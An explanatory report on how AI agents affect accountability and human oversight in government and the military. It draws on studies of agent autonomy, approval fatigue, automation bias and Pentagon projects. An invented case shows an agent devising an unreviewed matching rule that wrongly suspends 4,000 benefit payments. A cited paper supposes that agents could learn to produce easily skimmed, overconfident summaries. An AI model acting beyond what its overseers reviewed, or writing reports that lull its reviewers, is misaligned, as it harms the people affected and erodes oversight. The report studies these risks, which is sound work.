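# AI agents and accountability in government and military use

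## What is accountability, and how could an AI agent change its reach?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, databases and websites. Governments and armed forces are already experimenting with agents in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, according to *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The officials who do such work today answer to others who can require an explanation of what they did, judge it and act on that judgment. Political scientists call this accountability. Courts enforce it when they strike down an unlawful decision, and legislatures do so when they summon a minister. The worry about agents is that these institutions may be unable to hold anyone accountable for some official acts, because no official chose the act or no usable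 trace of it survives.

### Agents, fixed programs and chatbots

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model and some "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools and so lets it take discretionary actions. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The scaffolding turns that text into commands to a database or a mail server, feeds the results back to the model and prompts it for the next step. The cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. NIST confined its inquiry to systems whose actions leave "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". This test is also useful in public administration, where such changes include a closed case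 file or a payment that does not arrive.

In much government software, programmers write out every rule in advance, whereas an AI agent works out its steps during the job. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such software "hand-coded" and gives the benefits-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples. When those platforms failed, the cause was typically a rule coded wrongly or a policy distorted in the coding. A hand-coded system can have thousands of rules, and their combined effect can be too complex for anyone to follow, but the rules exist in writing before the program handles a case.

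Unlike an agent, a chatbot whose every answer is read by a person gives advice but does not act on it. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, as Rystrøm and colleagues recount, but this advice harmed nobody until a person followed it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* draws a similar contrast between generative AI, which may describe what should happen, and an agent, which "can attempt to do it".

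A coding agent writes, tests and changes software. In announcing a programme of standards for agents, NIST noted that they can now work on their own for hours and write and debug code. This complicates the contrast between agents and fixed programs, because a coding agent can produce an ordinary program that then runs for years with no AI in it. An agent doing clerical work may also write a short script as one step among many, and its users may never learn that the script existed.

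The label "agent" is a poor guide to accountability because companies use it differently. CSIS found that IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots from their definitions of an agent, while the consultancy McKinsey describes a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. It also found that vendors can sell a simple preprogrammed script as an agent. CSIS suggests that buyers ask what a system can start by itself and what needs a person's approval, and those questions are more useful for accountability than the label.

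### Accountability as a relationship

The standard account of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens. He complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be one official or a whole agency, and the forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but AI researchers have since adopted his definition, and *No One to Blame* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

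Scholars disagreed about whether the last element was necessary. Some held that reporting and debate were enough, but Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it an official is only providing information. He chose the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still win redress for the people who complain to them. Because only the possibility is required, a forum that investigates a mistake, hears the explanation and takes no further action has still held someone to account.

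Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability in this sense, but not as sufficient for it. An agency could publish all its code and still answer to nobody if no particular body had the job of examining the code and demanding an explanation.

Moral blame is also different from accountability. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson writes that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. A minister may have to answer to parliament for the blunder of a junior official she has never met, which makes her accountable for it though quite possibly blameless.

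Legal liability is narrower than accountability, because courts are only one of several kinds of forum that can hold a public body to account. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts apply detailed legal standards. But he noted in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and those bodies still answered to auditors and parliaments.

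### Five conditions for a single act

Bovens's definition describes an ongoing relationship, but an investigator who wants to know whether a particular act is open to account needs something closer to a checklist. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards and having some capacity to sanction. Adding Bovens's forum to these four gives five conditions.

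1. **An identifiable actor.** Some official or organisation must own the conduct.
2. **A record.** Enough evidence must survive to show what happened and why.
3. **A forum with authority.** Some body must have the power to demand an explanation and judge it.
4. **A standard.** The forum needs a rule or norm that it can actually apply to the act.
5. **A consequence or remedy.** Something must be able to follow from the judgment, for the actor or for the person harmed.

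Remedies belong on the list because the public expects service failures to be put right. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) takes this point from research on social accountability. For example, someone whose benefit payments have stopped usually wants the money more than they want the official reprimanded.

The reach of accountability is the range of official acts that meet all five conditions. An act may be within one forum's reach but not another's, as when an auditor can open files that a claimant's lawyer never sees. The conditions also depend on one another. Without a record, an investigator may be unable to tell who acted or whether anyone broke a rule. For agents, the main record is the agent log, the stored account of an agent's instructions, data, tool use, outputs and approvals. The Government of Canada wants departments to keep this log in a system that the agent cannot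 change.

### The problem of many hands

Officials were hard to hold responsible long before AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Bovens describes what an organisation finally does as a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A decision crosses a series of desks and committees. New members take over existing practices, or what they believe to be existing practices, add ideas of their own, and often leave before anyone finds out that the ideas do not work.

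Each official can then offer the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson argues that the excuse must fail, because if it worked for one person it would work for everyone, and nobody would be responsible. He thinks investigators can pursue individuals much further than they usually do, but he concedes that the damage a large organisation does can exceed the sum of everything its members did wrong. For those cases he proposes giving named people the job of finding and correcting faults in the organisation's design, so that they can be blamed next time if they neglected it. He notes that this adds more people to a problem caused by having too many involved.

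Forums have cruder ways around the problem. They can hold the organisation liable as a body, or make the person at the top answer for everyone below. They can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suitable only for small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or they can try to measure each individual's contribution, which is the fairest method and the most laborious. A forum may also choose not to assign individual blame. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 made that choice for political reasons, after interviewing hundreds of people and reading top-secret files. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

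Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility *void*, in which several people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from *fragmented* responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Fragmented responsibility is awkward for a forum, but the forum can work through it with patience and a good record. The "responsibility gap" debate, which has been most active about weapons, concerns whether machines create true voids.

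AI agents increase the number of parties that contribute to an outcome. One company trains the model, another may build the scaffolding, and a government department writes the instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, finds that this division of labour leaves no participant with a complete view of the risks. Firms that supply the tools an agent uses often fall outside the Act's main categories.

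### Four thousand suspended payments

An invented case shows how the conditions work. A benefits agency asks an agent to find claimants whose declared earnings don't match their tax records, and allows it to suspend suspicious claims. One evening the agent starts comparing the two sets of records. Many tax entries lack an identity number, so the agent writes a script that matches people by surname and date of birth instead. The script links thousands of claimants to strangers' tax records. By morning the agent has suspended 4,000 payments, nearly all of them wrongly.

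The agency is the actor because it holds the legal power to pay or withhold payment. Identifying an individual is harder. The manager who wrote the instruction didn't mention surnames, and the technician who granted the permission expected the agent to use it on one case at a time. In the opinion piece *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the decisive judgments in such systems are these earlier choices about objectives and limits. Canada's guide would have a human owner named in advance, who remains accountable even when the agent acts alone within its permissions.

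The investigator depends on the records the agency chose to keep. If the log holds the script and the data it used, a competent programmer could find the faulty line quickly. If the script was a temporary file and the agent deleted it, the investigator has little beyond the 4,000 altered entries. Asking the model for its reasons will produce a fluent answer, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such answers need not reflect the real basis of a decision.

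Claimants have a forum because they can appeal, but each appeal concerns one payment, and a tribunal that hears a single case may never learn of the other 3,999. An auditor or an ombudsman is better placed to see the pattern. Benefits law provides a clear standard for judging the outcome, because it defines who is entitled to payment. Judging the conduct is harder, because a forum would have to decide how much care an agency owes before it uses an agent on live claims. The possible consequences also differ: the agency can restore the money, a manager can lose a promotion, and engineers can reconfigure the agent or switch it off, though the agent has no salary or reputation to lose.

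Suppose a clerk made the same error, matching by surname and suspending the same 4,000 claims. The clerk has a name and a supervisor, but may also have been following a vague instruction. The record could well be worse than the agent's, since the clerk might only half remember the method and nobody might have saved the spreadsheet. But the clerk can answer questions at an inquiry, though perhaps not honestly, and could lose their job. The appeal routes and entitlement rules are the same in both cases.

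The most visible difference between the two cases is time. At five minutes a file, a clerk would need about 333 hours, or roughly nine working weeks, to suspend 4,000 payments, and angry claimants would be calling within the first week. But any kind of automation brings speed, and a fixed program, or a clerk with a bulk-update button, could also do the damage in a night. The agent's own, narrower contribution was the rule that stopped the payments, which had not existed the evening before and which no one at the agency had read.

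### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

How far a person could have intervened depends on what human oversight the agent has. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets out the common terms. A human *in the loop* takes a direct part in the process and, in the stricter sense that matters here, must approve each action before it happens. A human *on the loop* oversees and can stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. When the human is *off* or *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the process.

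Armed forces use the same scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches it to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which puts the human in the loop. With a supervised weapon, operators can monitor an engagement and halt it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all three. The Congressional Research Service stresses that a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to deploy the weapon, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update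 the directive within 90 days. On the civilian side, Australia's guidance for government agencies calls for a human either in or on the loop, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

In the benefits case, a human in the loop would be a caseworker who approves each of the 4,000 suspensions. A caseworker who approves the whole batch with one click is still nominally in the loop but has much less control, even before allowing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. A human on the loop would be a duty officer who sees the count rising at two in the morning and can halt the suspensions. Canada's guide describes a further arrangement, in which the agent acts on delegated permissions, logs what it did and notifies the user. If that notice arrives in the morning, after the agent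 has suspended all 4,000 payments, no human was on the loop while it acted.

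## Are AI agents in government and the military acting with less human oversight?

It is plausible that officials in some government offices now supervise AI agents less closely, but no published figures confirm this for any government as a whole. The claim is an inference from three things that can change independently: how hard a task an agent can finish alone, how much freedom its users allow it, and what official bodies have deployed. Researchers have measured the first two, mostly on software work in private companies. The evidence about governments consists largely of announcements and officials' remarks.

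### How hard a task can an agent finish alone?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who finish. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the human time, *t*:

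*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* log *t* − *a*))

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the fit. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, which happens when *b* log *t* equals *a*.

In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results on harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks, which have checkable answers.

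METR warns that a 27-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, and this speed itself makes supervision harder, since a supervisor who checks once an hour may find several hours' worth of human work already done. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, far below what a benefits office would need before it let an agent suspend payments. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

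Official work is often messier than METR's tests, which are self-contained and mostly have clear criteria for success. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A caseworker deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment also has to use judgment, with no answer key to check against.

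Reanalyses support the trend in time horizons better than the exact values. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours.

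The discrepancy is larger when AI companies measure the work they themselves give to agents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from general capability scores. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If so, agents have at least even odds of completing OpenAI's everyday research tasks only when those tasks take a few hours or less. Government casework is probably more like that everyday work than like METR's tests, at least in its untidiness.

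People can keep making the decisions as agents become more capable. OpenAI says its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

### How much freedom do users give agents?

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. It includes data on Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time required the user's approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in over 40%.

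Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone.

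The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger jobs. Anthropic concluded that people were allowing its models less autonomy than the models could handle.

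The study also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest work to 67% on complex work. These figures are less certain than they look, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see whether a person checked the work afterwards. Nearly half the actions were software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about public administration. Irreversibility is also a narrow test of harm. Each of the 4,000 suspensions in the benefits example would probably count as reversible because the agency can restore the money, but by then a claimant may have missed a rent payment.

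In August 2026, after that study, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A second AI system, a classifier, now checks each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. Anthropic justified the change partly by how little attention people gave to the old prompts. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with the permission checks bypassed. These figures don't show whether people who do read the prompts catch the errors.

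Large organisations had to opt in at first, though Anthropic plans to make auto mode their default too. Staff at a government department that buys such a tool could then approve fewer actions without anyone in the department having decided on the change. Administrators can lock in a different setting, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But an investigator who asks who removed the approval step may be told that a software update changed the default.

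Other vendors' products differ widely in autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and grades their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser reach levels 4 and 5, and some give the user no easy way to step in until the task is over.

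The products most relevant to a government office are the 13 platforms that organisations use to build agents for routine business. Staff control these agents closely while configuring them, at autonomy level 1 or 2. Once in service, the agents often run at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a changed database entry can trigger one with no person involved. A user's main chance to control such an agent is therefore before it goes into service.

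Agents can also be hard to stop. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four had none despite running on their own, and some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some may have controls that are not documented. This is still a problem for government buyers, because an official cannot plan to be on the loop if the vendor has not described how to stop the agent.

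### What have governments put to work?

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". He said the department no longer had the people after cuts to staff and contract support, so agents would have to do the work and report back. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, also reports that Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role. Rojas said they should run without a person only where an agency has a sound framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and has set up a buffer zone within them, and that the agency should monitor the networks and tools continuously.

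Rojas, an official who works in IT security, is arguing for moving people from in the loop to on the loop. This isn't a department-wide policy, and he didn't say how many agents already run this way. His argument shows that oversight can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. An agency that loses half its reviewers will review less, whether the work comes from an agent, a fixed program or a junior clerk. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child, where whoever handed over the gun remains responsible.

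Much of what other officials described there was more modest. One official estimated that the State Department's chatbot saves its users about two hours a week. The Library of Congress runs experiments in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, and receives more proposals than it can support. Some of these trials will never become routine services, and those that stay in the sandbox don't change existing oversight.

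The United Arab Emirates has announced a much larger plan, to run half of its government services on agents. Meeting that target would not show how many decisions are made without human approval. Trade licensing, for example, would count towards the half whether agents only gathered the documents and an official signed each licence, or agents issued the licences unaided.

The Pentagon's most prominent agent project is Agent Network, which it announced in June 2026. According to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, the project's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The contractors include Palantir, which also supplies the Maven targeting system. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* names the US European, Pacific and Southern Commands as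 the first operating partners.

The Pentagon said in its announcement that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By this description, it is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends an action and leaves the formal decision to a person. The announcement does not explain how much the agents shape that decision by filtering which findings reach the commander, or how long a commander spends on options that arrive within seconds. A press release also cannot show how people will use the system. The Pentagon has promised testing and operational evaluation.

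Agents already do plenty of less dramatic work in the department. In March 2026 Google made a tool for building agents available to Pentagon staff, and an unnamed Pentagon source told the news site Breaking Defense that staff had created more than 100,000 "semi-autonomous" agents within five weeks. The tasks ranged from analysing images to drafting reports. The figure covers all agents created, some of which may have run only once, and an agent that drafts a report for an officer to edit changes nothing beyond the draft. A defence intelligence security official unconnected with Agent Network told Washington Technology that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and thought that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

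In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Faster adoption leaves less time to design and test human supervision, though it does not necessarily weaken it. The update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons could matter more, because it could change how much human judgment the use of force requires.

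The Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 is still only a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the first commander and aims for initial operations by October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if legislation does not come, so part of the work could begin anyway.

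The command's name suggests more independence for machines than its mission does, which the memo describes as building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. An unmanned drone may have a pilot many miles away, who is as much in the loop as the pilot of a manned aircraft. The published plan does not specify how many of the command's drones will select targets without an operator.

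### Does it follow that oversight is shrinking?

The argument that human oversight is declining is roughly that agents can finish harder tasks than they could a year ago, and that experienced users approve fewer of their actions one by one. Vendors are designing their products for this lighter supervision. Governments are buying those products, and some governments are also cutting staff, so officials will probably come to supervise agents as lightly as programmers do.

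How programmers supervise AI agents is a weak guide to how officials do. Programmers can usually test code before it goes live and restore the old version if it fails, so it is sensible for them to let an agent run. A caseworker who suspends a payment or a soldier who fires a missile has neither safeguard. Officials also work under rules that most programmers do not have, such as Canada's guide, Australia's guidance and the Pentagon's directive. However, none of these requires a person to approve every action, so an agency could comply and still loosen its supervision considerably. Written rules are also weak evidence of what busy staff do.

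Whether oversight has fallen also depends on what the agent replaces. Supervision has fallen if the agent takes over from a caseworker who read each file. If it replaces a fixed program that already ran unsupervised overnight, supervision may not have changed, or may have improved if the agent stops to ask questions. Some of Agent Network's scanning may be work that no analyst had time to do before, in which case there was no earlier oversight to reduce.

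No public count exists of the actions that AI agents in government take without supervision. The available figures are poor substitutes because time horizons measure what agents can do and the number of Pentagon agents mostly reflects enthusiasm for them. A useful count would start with actions that have lasting effects outside the agent, which is the test NIST uses. It would record how many of these actions had a person in the loop (approving them), on the loop (monitoring and able to intervene) or neither, and give the same figures for the people or systems that did the work before. An agency that keeps agent logs and has good records from before it used agents could produce this count for its own services.

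## Does human approval keep someone answerable?

When a person approves an agent's action, a court or an auditor has someone to question. But the answers will be of little use if that person had no real chance to judge the action and can say only that the system recommended it. Approvers are answerable in more than name when they could have found a good reason to refuse and were free to do so. People often miss errors even when they have only a few recommendations to check, and an agent may send them hundreds in a day.

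### What an approver needs

Governments required people to check algorithms' recommendations well before AI agents arrived. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, and another 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Only seven called for "meaningful" human review, and none of those defined the word precisely. Green infers from these seven that a reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

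Suppose a caseworker in the benefits example must approve each suspension, and her screen shows a claimant's declared earnings beside a much higher figure from a stranger's tax records. To notice the mistake, she needs to see how the agent matched the records, know that a surname and birth date are weak proof of identity, and have a few minutes to open both files. An officer who approves a strike needs the same kinds of information, knowledge and time, but often has less time.

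She also needs the authority to refuse, and she may still approve if refusing has consequences for her, such as a missed target or an argument with her manager. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for staff to defer to a system. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Green notes that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. These requirements leave a good record of each refusal, but they also make it easier to agree with the algorithm than to override it.

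Explanations written by the AI do not reliably help. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations. The caseworker would do better with the evidence itself, in this case the two files and the matching rule.

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. But according to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has postponed the duties on such systems to December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others. According to the paper, the Act's oversight provisions are also ill-suited to software designed to run largely without people.

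### How well do people check a machine's advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These rates include changes from wrong to right, so they don't show how often people made mistakes by deferring.

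Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied those mistakes directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. These shares are small partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

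Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers classed as aversion to algorithms. That probably overstates distrust. The 516 cadet trials roughly equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

The cadets' results suggest that training may help, though the study cannot prove that it made the difference. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. But the survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, with no commander waiting for an answer, so it cannot show what happens to their judgment over a long shift. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than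 its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from senior officers' decisions, not from a bias in the person at the screen.

Automation bias does not always appear. In experiments about teachers' performance, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's when other evidence contradicted it. But they tended to accept predictions of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Human reviewers can therefore introduce prejudice into a decision as well as catch it.

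Reviewers sometimes do well in real offices too. Green, citing *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. That paper also cites earlier research in which time pressure increased over-reliance on decision-support systems and social accountability reduced automation bias. If accountability has the same effect on people reviewing AI agents, they will check more carefully when they expect to explain their decisions to somebody.

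None of these experiments involved an agent that repeatedly asks for permission. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of its coding agent's requests, which could mean that nearly all the requests were safe or that few users were reading them. To find out, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

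Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so an official whose click could stop someone's rent money might read more carefully. Low stakes could explain some of the decline, since people tire faster of work that doesn't matter to them. Still, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert. Although the classifier scored better, it is still unclear who is answerable for the 11% of commands it missed, because no person approved them.

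Users of the coding agent reject 39% of its plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some rejections will reflect taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that officials should approve methods as well as single actions. A manager who read "match claimants by surname and date of birth" could see the flaw at once, whereas a caseworker could approve hundreds of suspensions without seeing it. But the agent in the benefits example devised that method halfway through the job, so it would have had to stop and ask for approval again.

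Repeated approval may also weaken the skills it depends on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. A caseworker who has approved an agent's matches for two years may be out of practice at matching records herself. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success when training models, tired reviewers could teach the models to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

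Most of their evidence on fading skills comes from older kinds of automation, people using chatbots, and developers' own accounts. It doesn't show how fast the skills of people who supervise agents decline, and they describe the training loop as a possibility without measuring it. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent requests permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

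### Twenty seconds a case

Even an alert, well-trained reviewer needs time. Suppose an agency's AI agents make 50,000 decisions a day and it employs 40 reviewers, who each work seven hours. Their combined 280 hours allow about 20 seconds per case. At five minutes per case, the agency would need about 595 reviewers. If it lost half its reviewers to staff cuts like those the US Agriculture Department has made, each case would get about ten seconds.

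The agency could instead check a random 2% of cases. Its reviewers would then have 1,000 cases a day and about 17 minutes for each, enough to open the files and see how the agent reached its decision. Suppose also that a fault affects 50 of the day's 50,000 cases. Each faulty case has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. If the fault recurs every day, the chance rises to about 95% over three days. Having a faulty case in the sample is not the same as recognising the fault, though. If reviewers recognise it only half the time, the daily chance of finding it falls to about 40%.

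On an average day, the sample contains one of the 50 faulty cases, and the other 49 people get no review. But with 17 minutes for a case, a reviewer can find the cause of the error, and the agency can then search its agent logs for everyone else the fault affected. Without usable logs, sampling loses much of its value. Checking every case for 20 seconds would stop about seven of the 50 errors if reviewers caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. However, those seven cases could go to seven different reviewers, who would each refuse one case without time to ask what went wrong.

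Sampling is also poor at finding rare errors. If a fault affects only one person, their case has a 2% chance of review, and otherwise they have to rely on an appeal or on whatever right to human review the law provides. Nobody has approved the 49,000 decisions outside the sample, so whoever decided that a 2% check was enough must answer for them.

### Who takes the blame?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight fail to prevent harm and also cause it, because they make flawed systems seem safe enough to use. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informed decisions about help for jobseekers. When critics objected, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that a person would review. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score in sentencing, but upheld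 one sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it must not change any sentence.

In Green's view, these rules harm accountability by moving the blame from the leaders who choose a system to the junior staff who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigative work "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and researchers had already shown that such systems were less accurate on Black faces. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers.

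The officers could have investigated better, as Green accepts. A tool that is usually wrong can still be useful if detectives treat its matches as leads to check. But a chief who knows the error rate also knows that officers can't rely on a match without checking it, and so should have to explain how the department made sure they did.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technological system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges.

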